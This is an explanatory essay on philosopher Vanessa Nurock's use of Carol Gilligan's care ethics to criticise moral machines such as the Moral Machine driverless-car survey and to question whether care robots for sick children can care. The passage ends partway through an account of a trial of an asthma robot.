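# Vanessa Nurock on Carol Gilligan, care ethics and technology

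## What Nurock takes from Carol Gilligan

Vanessa Nurock is a French philosopher who works on moral and political philosophy and the ethics of new technologies. She is professor of philosophy at Université Côte d'Azur and holds its UNESCO chair in the Ethics of the Living and the Artificial. The first of her books listed in Côte d'Azur University's *The Chair holder* is a 2008 study of John Rawls, the American theorist of justice. She then edited *Carol Gilligan et l'éthique du care* (2010) and wrote *Sommes-nous naturellement moraux ?* ("Are we naturally moral?", 2011). In 2022 she and the philosopher Marie-Hélène Parizeau edited *Le care au cœur de la pandémie*, on care and vulnerability during COVID-19. Technology has since become her main subject. Nurock (2024), in *Quelle éthique pour les nouvelles technologies?*, considers nanotechnology, genetics and artificial intelligence together,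 and *Care in an Era of New Technologies* came out in 2025.

Much of this work draws on Carol Gilligan, the American psychologist who published *In a Different Voice* in 1982. Gilligan argued that psychologists of moral development had treated one way of reasoning about right and wrong as the whole of moral maturity, and so had misjudged people who reasoned differently. Nurock revised the French translation of the book for its 2008 edition, according to Zaccaï-Reyners's *Les voix de l'éthique* (2010). That edition restored the word "voice" to the title, which the first French publisher had changed to *Une si grande différence* ("So great a difference").

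### Three approaches to ethics

In her later arguments, Nurock contrasts care ethics with two better-known families of moral theory, rule-based ethics and consequentialism. In rule-based ethics, an act is right if it follows rules or duties, whatever its results. In consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best results, so a lie or a theft may be right if enough good comes of it. In care ethics, morality is centrally about attending to particular people, their needs and the relationships that connect them. French writers usually keep the English word "care", because no single French word covers both the concern and the work.

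Gilligan developed her position in opposition to Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist she had collaborated with at Harvard. Kohlberg held what care ethicists call the justice perspective, the view that mature moral judgement settles competing claims by impartial, universal principles. He did not think of justice as a code, and wrote that principles, unlike rules, have no exceptions.

Nurock had already studied Rawls when she came to this dispute, which she retraces in "Généalogie de la morale automatisée", her chapter in *La société robotisée*, edited by Parizeau and Kash (2019). Rawls needed an account of how children acquire a sense of justice. He took it from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in a 1963 article, and largely from Kohlberg in *A Theory of Justice*. In this account, love of one's parents widens into trust in one's associates and finally into attachment to principles. Rawls gave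 the emotions a larger part in this growth than Kohlberg did, but the psychology that Gilligan attacked still helped support the theory of justice on which Nurock had written her first book.

### Kohlberg's interviews and the Heinz dilemma

Piaget had studied morality partly by watching boys play marbles and asking them about the rules. Kohlberg used only interviews. His interviewers presented a moral dilemma, which Nurock defines as a choice between two options that are equally desirable, or equally undesirable, from a moral point of view. They asked what the person in the story ought to do, then asked about ten more questions to draw out the reasons for the answer. The full test had three parallel forms with three dilemmas each. In each form, the first dilemma was a conflict between life and law, the second between conscience and punishment, and the third between authority and contract.

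Kohlberg wanted to know how people argued. Their decision did not affect the score, since neither answer can be correct if neither option is better. Scorers coded the reasons by a strict and often revised procedure and placed each subject on a scale of six stages. People at the bottom reasoned from punishment and their own advantage, those in the middle from social expectations and the law, and those at the top from universal principles of justice. People at the top could put themselves in each party's place in turn and look for a solution that all of them could accept.

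The best known of the dilemmas concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is close to death from a rare cancer. A pharmacist in their town has discovered a radium drug that might save her. A dose costs him $400 to make and he charges $4,000 for it. Heinz has gone to everyone he knows and tried every legal means, and he has $2,000, half the price. He asks the pharmacist to sell the drug for less or to let him pay the rest later. The pharmacist refuses: he discovered the drug and he intends to make money from it. Heinz, desperate, thinks of breaking into the pharmacy. (Another common version halves all the sums, which changes nothing in the problem.)

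Gilligan compared the answers of two eleven-year-olds, whom she called Jake and Amy. Jake thought that Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. He saw a conflict between two values and ranked them, and an interviewer trained on Kohlberg's scale could easily follow his reasoning.

Amy, by contrast, said that if Heinz stole the drug he might save his wife, but he might also go to prison, and then he could not get her more if she fell ill again. She thought the couple should talk it through and find some way to raise the money. A consequentialist could have mentioned the same consequences. Amy used them to show that theft was a poor way of looking after a sick woman who would go on needing her husband, and so to look for another way, rather than to choose between stealing and obeying the law.

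On Nurock's reading, Amy changed the problem. Kohlberg's story sets a husband's duty to his wife against the law of property. Amy saw a problem involving three people, and wanted to know why the pharmacist would not help and what might change his mind. Nurock describes the difference with two French verbs. Jake wants to *trancher*, to cut through the knot, and Amy wants to *dénouer*, to untie it. The interviewer expected a yes or no backed by a principle, so he did not recognise Amy's reply as an answer and kept repeating the question. Paperman (2015), in *L’éthique du care et les voix différentes de l’enquête*, describes how this made Amy hesitant and eventually rather flat, though she spoke well enough when a question made sense to her. She "fails" because the scorers mistook her refusal to accept the problem as posed for an inability to reason about it.

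A defender of Kohlberg could fairly reply that, in the story, Heinz has already tried every legal means and the pharmacist has already turned him down. Amy's proposal is therefore not available to him, and because she doesn't accept the terms of the thought experiment, her answer is no evidence of how she would reason under them. This objection is sound as far as it goes, and it leaves care ethics with the question of what to do when talking has failed. It is less effective as a defense of the scoring. Kohlberg claimed to measure the structure of moral reasoning in general, and he asked his interviewers to interpret, with some empathy, how each subject saw the situation. Gilligan was able to describe the structure of Amy's view from the same transcript, but the coding scheme could only place it low on a scale built for something else.

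Nurock concludes from this that whoever writes a moral dilemma has already decided a good deal about what will count as a moral answer. She makes the same point in her case against programming morality.

### The 2010 volume and its reception

*Carol Gilligan et l'éthique du care* is a 176-page collection about Gilligan and the politics of care. Its contributors include Nurock, Gilligan herself, the sociologist Patricia Paperman, who writes on the political reach of care ethics, and the philosopher Sandra Laugier. Nurock's chapter is about seventeen pages long. Paperman refers to it when she recalls that Gilligan had worked with Kohlberg and that the leading theories of the early 1980s took no account of women's points of view. Nurock applies care ethics to intelligent machines in her later writing.

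Gilligan's essay is titled "Une voix différente. Un regard prospectif à partir du passé" ("A different voice: a look forward from the past"). Paperman and Laugier (2011) print a text by her with the same title in *Le souci des autres* and trace that text to a lecture she gave in Paris in 2009. In the 2010 essay, Gilligan returns to her original question of whether the theory or the women were at fault when women kept scoring badly on tests like Kohlberg's. She finds a problem on both sides. The theory lacked a voice, and women were living among authorities whose account of the world did not match what the women knew from experience.

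She then gives the phrase "different voice" a political sense. "The different voice is a voice of resistance", she writes, meaning resistance to patriarchy, which she understands as a social order that divides human qualities into masculine and feminine and ranks the masculine above the feminine. In such an order, care looks like a feminine ethic, a matter of women's kindness or self-sacrifice. She argues that in a democracy where everyone has an equal voice, care is a feminist ethic because it rejects both the division and the ranking. She also insists that people are interdependent. Nobody is the self-sufficient individual of much moral theory, so care cannot be a special service that the strong provide for a few dependent people.

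The volume appeared during a quarrel over care. In the spring of 2010 Martine Aubry, then leader of the French Socialist Party, had spoken of care as a way to renew political debate, and politicians of several parties dismissed the idea as sentimentality. Other critics, some of them feminists, accused Gilligan of essentialism, for treating attention to others as part of women's nature and so confirming an old stereotype. Paperman and Laugier answer that care ethics begins from the historical fact that societies assigned the work of care to women and then undervalued it. Describing that arrangement does not imply that it is natural, and Gilligan's wording in the 2010 essay supports them.

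The philosopher Fabienne Brugère reviewed the volume that October together with two other books on care. Her review, *Quelle société voulons-nous ?*, is a useful source on Gilligan's essay, but Brugère also uses it to argue for her own political views. After reporting the passages on resistance and interdependence, she calls for public policies of care and criticises Marie Garrau and Alice Le Goff, who wrote one of the other two books, for hesitating to propose any. Her examples of care in politics are the charity kitchens of the Restos du cœur, the defence of small local hospitals, and the hope that care might give new content to liberty, equality and fraternity. These views are not evidence of what the contributors to the volume thought, and the review mentions Nurock only as the volume's editor.

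### Tronto and the parts of care

Gilligan described a way of reasoning. French writers turned to the American political theorist Joan Tronto for an account of what people do when they care for someone. Her *Moral Boundaries* (1993) came out in French in 2009 as *Un monde vulnérable*. According to La Vie des idées (2009), the book starts from the idea that everyone is vulnerable and that each person is more dependent at some times than at others, often in relations of unequal power. Tronto also treats care as work and, as Brugère notes, asks why market societies leave so much of it to women, immigrants and the working poor.

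Tronto divides this work into phases. Caring about is noticing that someone has a need. Taking care of, which she later renamed "caring for", is accepting responsibility for making sure someone meets the need. Care-giving is the hands-on work, and care-receiving is the recipient's response, which shows whether the care helped. She later added caring with, in which citizens share the responsibilities and work of care fairly and can trust one another to keep doing so. One phase can happen without another. A government may take responsibility for old people without paying enough nurses, and a nurse may give excellent care to a patient she has had no time to get to know.

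A rougher division than Tronto's, between caring for someone and caring about them, is enough for the argument about care robots. Caring for someone means doing the tasks that meet their needs, while caring about them means being concerned for them. "Caring for" in this sense is wider than Tronto's phase of that name.

### Does the argument need a difference between the sexes?

Psychologists contested Gilligan's evidence almost from the start. The anthology *An Ethic of Care* collects much of the early dispute, including contributions from Lawrence Walker, Catherine Greeno and Eleanor Maccoby. Critics objected that if women do not generally reason in terms of care and men in terms of justice, Gilligan built her theory on a difference that barely exists. In 2000, the psychologists Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde published a meta-analysis of the available studies. They found that women leaned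 somewhat towards care and men somewhat towards justice, but both differences were too small to support the idea of a separate morality for each sex.

Gilligan had partly guarded against this. She wrote that theme, not gender, characterizes the different voice. Paperman adds that in Gilligan's own studies most people moved between the two perspectives, and that some men spoke in the voice of care while some women did not. Paperman still reports one strong sex difference, which is that only men used the justice perspective alone. This pattern at the extreme could coexist with a small average difference. But it rests on Gilligan's own interviews, and one set of these, about the decision to have an abortion, included only women.

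Nurock's use of Gilligan depends on very little of this. In her chapter for Parizeau and Kash, she makes no general claim about how girls reason. She does say that Kohlberg had in mind a white, middle-class man from America or Europe as the moral subject, but this criticism of his model would hold even if men and women had the same average scores. She needs to show only that some people reason as Amy did and that Kohlberg's test could not register it, and one clear case is enough for that.

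Nurock also depends on the claim that Amy's way of thinking is a mature form of moral judgement, not a charming evasion of a hard choice. No comparison of the sexes could settle this, and a transcript of one eleven-year-old cannot prove it. Ordinary adult life offers better support, since a pharmacist who has refused can sometimes be persuaded, and people tend to think worse of a husband who never tried.

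## Can morality be programmed from rules or outcomes?

Nurock's first argument about technology concerns moral machines, which people build to make moral decisions. She thinks their designers repeat the mistake of Amy's interviewer, who offered a child two answers and did not recognise a third. The designers have a serious case of their own, which they have made mostly by discussing cars.

### The case for moral machines

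When a driverless car cannot avoid an accident, its software determines who gets hurt. This is true even if engineers leave ethics out of the code, because the car will then follow instructions they wrote for other purposes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue that people should therefore agree beforehand on how cars ought to behave in such accidents, however rare these are. They also see an opportunity for a community to decide what it believes is right and have machines that, unlike human drivers, follow that decision every time.

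One way to program morality into a self-driving car is to write rules. Anyone can read a rule before an accident, a regulator can check whether the car obeys it, and it protects a poor pedestrian as well as a rich one. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed such rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more.

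A consequentialist designer would instead give the car a goal, such as causing the least expected harm. For each possible manoeuvre, the software multiplies the probability of injuring each person by the severity of the injury, adds up the results and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Engineers can measure progress towards such a goal and compare versions of the software. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) describe a simpler form of the idea, in which cars should save as many lives as possible.

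### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad's team wanted to know what the public expects of these cars. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened their website, the Moral Machine, in June 2016. Visitors judged accidents in sets of thirteen. In each accident, a car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. One accident in each set was entirely random. The other twelve tested six contrasts, with two accidents each: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and many and few. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

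The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each contrast, they calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, though less strongly. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for high status was stronger where incomes were more unequal.

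Awad and colleagues said they had built the site to start a global conversation and inform policymakers. They warned that a self-selected sample could not be the final word, and they accepted that policymakers might refuse, as the German commission had, to favour the young. They also acknowledged that they had simplified the scenarios by making every death certain and never asking anyone to choose between a stranger and a wife or child. The last omission is a large one for care ethics, although the team's earlier work had found no strong effect of such ties on people's answers.

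Some of the same researchers had already proposed a more direct use for the data. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) set out to automate ethical decisions using the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine users. Their method uses each person's choices to infer a weight for each feature of an accident, then combines these individual weights into one set for the whole population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes how a car could use the combined weights. The car would list the features of each option as numbers *x*, multiply each number by the population's weight *w* for that feature, and choose the option with the highest total, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … .

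A car built this way follows a poll, which is different from following a moral rule or minimising harm. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that the designers of such a system claimed only that its decisions were "credible", and a credible decision need not be ethical. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, more bluntly calls the whole experiment a market survey on the acceptance of a dangerous technology. Defenders of rules and consequentialists could both agree with him, so an argument against the poll does not refute either view.

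### From marbles to trolleys

Nurock's 2019 chapter is a genealogy of the idea that morality can be automated. She traces the idea to cognitive science and the psychology of moral development, both of which Rawls drew on.

Rawls held that a just person has to understand justice, rather than apply it as a machine runs a program, and that this understanding gives her a motive to act justly. To describe this capacity, he borrowed an analogy from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Children produce and understand sentences they have never heard, which Chomsky explained by an unconscious grammar shared by all humans. Children also judge situations they have never met. Rawls suggested looking for the principles that, together with a person's beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, would generate such judgements. People need not be able to state these principles, just as few speakers can state their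 grammar. Rawls offered this as a plausible hypothesis in support of his theory of justice, and later researchers turned it into an experimental programme.

The emphasis on rules came from Piaget. He studied the game of marbles because boys pass its rules down among themselves, with something like a legal code and case law, and the rules survive only because the boys respect them. Older boys can also change the rules. Piaget wrote that all morality consists in a system of rules and that its essence is the respect people acquire for them. But he also wanted to know how equals learn to cooperate.

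Kohlberg replaced Piaget's games with dilemmas, but on Nurock's reading he never challenged Piaget's idea of what a rule is. He studied people's reasons to improve moral education, as Nurock (2020) points out in *¿Puede prestar cuidados la Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Can artificial intelligence provide care?"), and still had no thought of automating anything.

John Mikhail took the next step in the genealogy when he set out to develop Rawls's analogy with language. He popularised the trolley cases, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson had introduced. In one, a runaway tram is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever, but pushing the man seems wrong to them. Researchers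 change one detail at a time and infer unconscious principles from the pattern of answers.

Nurock stresses two differences between these researchers and Kohlberg. They collect intuitions and give little weight to justifications, which they suspect people of making up afterwards. They also aim to describe moral judgement, whereas Kohlberg wanted to establish what it should be. Nurock traces their method from two websites, Harvard's Moral Sense Test and the Moral Machine, to plans for programming cars, where a description of how people react becomes an instruction to a machine.

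This history cannot show that the idea is false, and it leaves out some of the alternatives. The German rules, for instance, came from a commission, not a survey of intuitions. The history is more useful as a record of what researchers discarded on the way to the Moral Machine, where visitors click on a picture. They discarded the motive to be just that Rawls's citizen has, the revising of rules that Piaget's boys do together, and the reasons that Kohlberg's subjects give.

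Nurock's objection to automated morality rests largely on these losses. If morality were only a matter of rules, she writes, any psychopath could be moral as long as he knew the code. A machine has no motive to act morally, and "autonomous" is the wrong word for one that did not give itself its rules. A designer can fairly answer that a car doesn't need to be good, only to behave as a good driver would. But then the car merely carries out a moral decision that people have made, and Nurock wants to know who those people are. A manufacturer could secretly program a car to save its passengers whatever the harm to others, or to rank some lives above others, and a hacker could change the ranking.

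### Does a dilemma have a right answer?

The 2020 article also argues that if neither option in a dilemma is better, as Nurock's definition requires, engineers cannot extract a correct answer from forty million responses to it.

A consequentialist will reject the first step of this argument. On this view, five deaths are worse than one, so the options at the lever are not evenly balanced, and by Nurock's definition the choice is not a dilemma. As it stands, the argument begs the question, because Nurock can call the choice a dilemma only by assuming that the number of deaths does not determine what is right, which the consequentialist denies.

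Nurock's 2019 chapter contains a better version of the argument, which is that nobody comes out of a dilemma unscathed because some "moral residue" always remains. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother has to choose which of her two children will live, and no reader can imagine her satisfied with her decision. Nurock also cannot imagine anyone rejoicing that their car made the right decision and ran over one person rather than five. The point holds even when one option is better, since a driver may be right to save the five and still owe something to the family of the one. A consequentialist can therefore still rank the options, but a car that picks the better one has not dealt with everything that matters morally, and somebody has to answer for the rest.

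The philosopher Travis LaCroix criticizes the same practice in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) by asking what dilemmas are for. LaCroix notes that Foot's subject was abortion, and that she wrote about trams because readers have fewer settled opinions about them. The proper use of such cases is to compare them, notice where intuitions change, and look for an explanation. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. She concluded only that if people have these intuitions, this principle may explain why.

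The improper use is as a benchmark, which in machine learning is a dataset with a measure of how well a system performs on it. Suppose a car's choices match the majority in the Moral Machine data nine times out of ten. The score shows how closely the car agrees with public opinion, and a researcher who reports it as a measure of ethics has made what LaCroix calls a category mistake. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a benchmark needs a true answer to check against, so anyone who benchmarks ethics is assuming that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions. Someone who denies that moral facts exist might reply that public opinion is then the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this, but wants researchers to be clear that they are measuring opinion.

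LaCroix's version is more careful than Nurock's in two places. He first says that dilemmas have no clear solution by design, then corrects this to say that they are difficult by design, which leaves open the possibility that they have an answer. He also concedes in a note that dilemmas could test a machine if philosophers had established that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, was correct. Philosophers have not established this, so a consequentialist needs to argue for the theory before using trolley cases to certify a car.

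### One crash by rule, by outcome and by care

Awad and colleagues give the example of a car that can save its three elderly passengers only by swerving into a teenager who is crossing the road illegally. The car might, for instance, be heading for a stopped lorry.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a rule for such cases. A car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks even someone who would divert the tram should accept this rule. The car therefore hits the lorry. The German commission also ruled that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. But somebody has to decide whether a teenager who steps into the road illegally is "involved", and people who have read the rule can still disagree about that.

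If the designer counts deaths, the car should swerve, since one death is better than three. Counting years of life instead can change the answer. If each passenger could expect twelve more years and the teenager sixty-five, swerving would save thirty-six years but lose sixty-five, so the car should stay on course. Somebody has to choose the unit before the goal can be measured, and that choice cannot itself be made by measurement.

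Nurock does not work through a case like this. A care ethicist would first ask who set up the choice. Someone decided how fast the car could go on that road and how closely it could follow other traffic, and someone else decided where teenagers could cross safely. The next question would be who can still change the situation. The company can slow its cars down near schools, and the city can build a crossing. After the accident, the company can tell the families what happened and correct the software. This analysis does not settle what the car should do in the last second before the accident.

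Amy's proposal leaves a real gap, because nobody can talk in the half second before a crash. Nurock's best reply comes from her later idea of relational responsibility, which Richard Brons explains in Ethics of Care's *A.I. doesn't care*, a review of her 2025 book. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Nurock describes responsibility as a shared commitment to sustain relations and prevent harm, rather than as blame after the event. She also wants ethical reflection at every stage of a technology's development. On this view, the time to talk is months before any crash, when engineers are deciding how the car will behave and can consult the people it will endanger. This is a good reply, but some crashes will still happen however carefully people talk, so the engineers still have to write code that covers them.

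Awad and colleagues also want people to talk beforehand, so the disagreement is partly about whether a forced choice between two pictures is a good way to hold that discussion. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of forcing a choice on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to say which group a car should save, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. With the extra option, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Like Amy, most people rejected the terms of the question when they could, although the researchers had offered them that option and she had not been offered one.

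The Moral Machine team replied that the extra option had an unfair advantage because it left out the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray made the wording harsher, support for equality fell on half the questions, although 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users who had set sliders to show how much each factor should count, and who could choose equality by leaving a slider in the middle. These users still favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equality, although people had favoured high-status characters in the game itself.

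Nurock is therefore right that a forced choice can produce preferences that people would disown, at least about gender and status. The evidence on age is mixed. The preference for saving more lives appears with every method. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of Bigman and Gray's eight questions, and the exception was the question about saving more lives. This does not prove the consequentialist right, but Nurock cannot dismiss his view that it is better to save more lives as a product of the website.

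### Crash rates and constitutions

Real cars seldom face anything like these scenarios. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes driving as a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Pencolé (2021), in *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, gives the examples of a lorry ahead that may turn, brake or tip over, and pedestrians who may hurry across or go back. The car's computer weighs combinations of risks. Dario Cecchini and two colleagues, whose paper appears in NC State's *Ditching the trolley problem* (2023), object that trolley cases also leave out the character of the people involved, which affects how we judge behaviour in traffic.

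Companies now defend driverless cars largely by their crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars have a far lower rate of injury crashes than the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. This measure is consequentialist but involves no dilemma, so Nurock's argument about dilemmas does not affect it. If the figures are sound, they are a strong reason to want such cars, and an ethic that starts from people's needs can hardly ignore the injuries prevented.

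But an overall crash rate does not show who bears the remaining risk. Awad and colleagues noted that even when harm is only possible, a car has to divide the risk among the people on the road. A car that gives more room to a lorry on its left may pass closer to a cyclist on its right. Engineers settle many such trade-offs without anyone noticing a dilemma, and Nurock's concern with who sets up the choice is more useful here than in the rare crash.

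Language models make it harder to tell whether developers still take the approach Nurock criticises. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character it wants them to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, but says they cannot anticipate every situation. One of its examples is close to care ethics. A model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, might come to put protecting itself above that person's needs. Anthropic does keep a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

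Nurock's description of automated morality as a system of binary rules does not fit this document, and her argument from dilemmas does not apply to it either. Her question about who decides does apply, because one company chose the values for everyone who uses the model. Her point about motives, which she took from Rawls, also applies. Even if a model answers as a person of good judgement would, the quality of its answers does not establish that it cares about the person it is answering.

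## Can a machine care?

Nurock asks this question in the English title of her 2020 article, "Can AI care?". Her answer depends on the difference between caring for someone and caring about them, which usually go together. Machines can do some care tasks, but she thinks no machine can be concerned for anyone. Her main examples are two robots for children with chronic illnesses who are too young to manage their treatment alone.

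### Robin and Meyko

Cañamero and Lewis at the University of Hertfordshire programmed Robin, a small humanoid Nao robot, to behave like a toddler with diabetes. They made it for children aged seven to twelve who have type 1 diabetes. Robin can say things like "hungry" and "hug me". MedCity News reports that Lewis told the BBC he wanted children to bond with the robot and feel responsible for it, so that they would understand how their actions could help with its diabetes. Lewis and Canamero (2015) tried Robin in two pilot studies in Italy. The children differed considerably in the support they needed and in how they behaved with Robin, but the researchers did not have to modify the robot.

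Meyko is a small blue figure, made in France, that reminds children to take their medicine. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Meyko le compagnon des enfants asthmatiques* describes how it works for Éloïse, who is eight and has asthma. When a dose is due, Meyko's face turns sad. Éloïse asks her parents for her inhaler and holds it near Meyko, which detects the inhaler's tag. She takes the medicine and hugs Meyko to confirm the dose, and it smiles again. Her parents set the times in an app, where they can also follow her treatment and share the record with her doctor. Meyko's founder, Sandrine Bender, has asthma herself and struggled as a child to remember her medicine every day.

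For Nurock, Robin is a toy that a child can identify with and that gives her a chance to use what she knows about her illness. The child does the caring, by noticing that Robin needs something and responding. Meyko takes over part of the parents' work and also gives the child the impression that it is concerned about her. Nurock worries that it therefore seems to care in both senses.

When a parent reminds a child to take her medicine, the reminder usually shows concern, and the child can reasonably see it that way. Meyko feels no concern, but its sad face and the hug encourage her to see its reminders the same way, and she takes her medicine to please the machine. Nurock thinks the child may then confuse its program with her parents' concern.

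A child who believes that Meyko is fond of her is wrong about a toy, as many children are. It would be more serious if she no longer understood that her parents were responsible for the reminders, or if Meyko's attention came to replace theirs. Éloïse is in little danger of this, since she has to ask her parents for the inhaler. The danger would be greater with a device that gave the medicine directly to a child alone at home.

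Nurock understands why parents need relief from some of the worry and work of a chronic illness. She accepts that manufacturers currently offer such devices only as a supplement to parental care, although she thinks Meyko is close to the limit. The problem would arise in full if a robot replaced the parents' concern, or began to fill in for it very early in a child's life. She concludes that caring is not AI's role, and that people should be careful about which activities they hand over to machines and which qualities they attribute to them.

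The article asserts that machines cannot care about anyone, but doesn't argue for it. No argument is necessary for Meyko, whose face turns sad at the hour the parents entered in the app, whatever sort of day the child has had. A parent who cared about the child would notice what sort of day it was. The contrast is less clear with a language model, which can respond to what a child says about her day. Someone who thinks such a system might one day have feelings would want a reason to rule this out.

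### Connexion, relation and the "as if"

*Care in an Era of New Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Nurock, 2025) extends the argument to new technologies in general. Nurock tries to avoid both stubborn resistance to them and a managerial faith in technical solutions. This report takes the details of her argument about care from Richard Brons's review for Ethics of Care, which mixes her views with his own.

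In Brons's account, Nurock contrasts connexion with relation. A connexion is a technical link that people can count and standardise, like a node in a network or a data point. A relation is reciprocal, and depends on empathy, recognition and responsibility for one another. She thinks new technologies multiply connexions while weakening relations. She draws on Sherry Turkle, who argues that digital media give people superficial contact at the expense of face-to-face empathy.

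Meyko's app shows the difference between a connection and a relationship. A father at work can see that his daughter has taken her eight o'clock dose, but not whether she was frightened. If the message prompts him to ring home, though, the connection has helped the relationship. Phone calls and letters are countable links too, and some friendships consist of little else. The distinction therefore cannot sort technologies into good and bad, but it does give designers a useful question. Nurock wants them to ask whether a technology encourages relationships or merely connections.

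In Brons's account, Nurock also argues that care robots do not pretend to feel affection, though people commonly think they do. A person who acts as if she cared knows at some level that she is pretending, while a machine only runs its program. The user treats the machine as if it had feelings, as when a child sees the sad face that designers gave Meyko and thinks that Meyko is sad. People could not form friendships or political communities without this readiness to find meaning in faces and words. Nurock thinks designers exploit it, often with good intentions, to nudge people towards healthier behaviour.

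Her greatest fear is that children who keep responding to machines that cannot respond to them will fail to develop empathy, and will grow up capable of connexion but not of relation. Brons goes further with his own claim that the more we automate care, the less we can experience it. His review contains no evidence for this prediction about whole societies. Children have long cared for dolls, which give them even less in return, without any obvious loss of empathy. A robot that reacts may affect them differently, but we need evidence to know whether it does.

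### Coeckelbergh's objection

A decade before Nurock's article, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh answered a similar complaint about machines in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2009). The objection is that machines can give only shallow care because they have no feelings for the patient. Coeckelbergh replies that much human care is shallow too, because nurses have too many patients and a lot of routine work, and their profession expects them to keep some emotional distance. If care without feeling is unacceptable, then much of the care hospitals already provide is unacceptable, and they should change that whether or not they use robots.

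A critic might answer that human care can at least improve. Coeckelbergh replies that machines could help improve it by taking over routine tasks and leaving nurses more time for personal attention. He adds that it is arguably less degrading to be treated like a thing by a machine than by a human being.

Coeckelbergh wants to judge care by what it enables people to do and be. He uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten human capabilities, which includes bodily health, emotional attachment, play and living with others. A robot might support some of these and not others, so he would decide case by case.

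He also imagines a "Care Experience Machine", which would give patients the experience of receiving all the care they need without human involvement. Most people would object to plugging patients into it, and he shares their intuition. He concludes that care has to restore real capabilities as well as feel good, but he finds it hard to say why the difference between real and virtual care should matter morally. Nurock's distinction suggests an answer, because a patient in the machine might feel that others were concerned for her when nobody was. If it is good to have people who care about you, she lacks something good whether or not she ever finds out.

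Nurock can accept most of Coeckelbergh's objection. Care ethicists, Tronto among them, have long criticised the way societies organise human care. Nurock can also accept that some tasks can be done without feeling. A child needs people who care about her, but she does not need every dose of medicine to be given with feeling. The remaining dispute is over whether patients would get the time that machines save, which depends on what hospitals do with their staff.

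Other philosophers have tried to build care ethics into the robots. In 2013 Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed that designers should assess a care robot by the moral elements Tronto identified in good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. They would look at one practice at a time, such as lifting a patient out of bed. A robot may lift him safely by itself, but a nurse who lifts him while wearing a powered frame is still close enough to see him wince. Designers ask whether the patient receives good care from the nurse and the robot together, so they don't need to ask whether the robot cares. If the care is poor, they can change the robot, as Meyko's designers could have done by keeping the reminders and leaving out the sad face.

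### Trials with sick children

An early experiment suggests that a less personal robot might be less enjoyable for children but teach them just as much. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, describes a study in which children with diabetes learned more when a robot quizzed them than with usual care. They enjoyed a more personal version of the robot more, but did not learn more from it. The trials with children in this part of the review had at most 57 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

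*Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* reports a trial of a system called PAL with 49 diabetic children aged 7 to 14 in the Netherlands and Italy. For three months, some had usual care while others also used PAL. The PAL users met a robot at the hospital at the start and end of the trial, and could play with an animated version of it on an app at home in between. They improved more than the others in their knowledge of diabetes, their self-care and their quality of life. PAL had no detectable effect on their blood glucose or on their parents' stress. The argument for such devices that Nurock finds easiest to accept is that they give parents some relief, and the finding on stress weakens it.

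In an earlier test of PAL, children bonded with the robot and increasingly saw it as a buddy that supported them and made them happy. But most of them stopped using the app after some weeks because it offered too little that was new. Children are unlikely to be replacing their parents with a companion they give up when they get bored, although they might keep using a more interesting machine for longer.

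The closest thing to a trial of Meyko is a trial of JOE, another French robot for children with asthma. JOE plays cartoons that teach a child how to take each medicine, and the parents receive a message after every scheduled dose. *Evaluation of Efficacy and Tolerance of JOE* describes the design of the trial, which was run by JOE's manufacturer, Ludocare. The trial randomly assigned 213 children aged 4 to 11 to standard treatment with or without JOE and counted their severe asthma attacks for up to twelve months.

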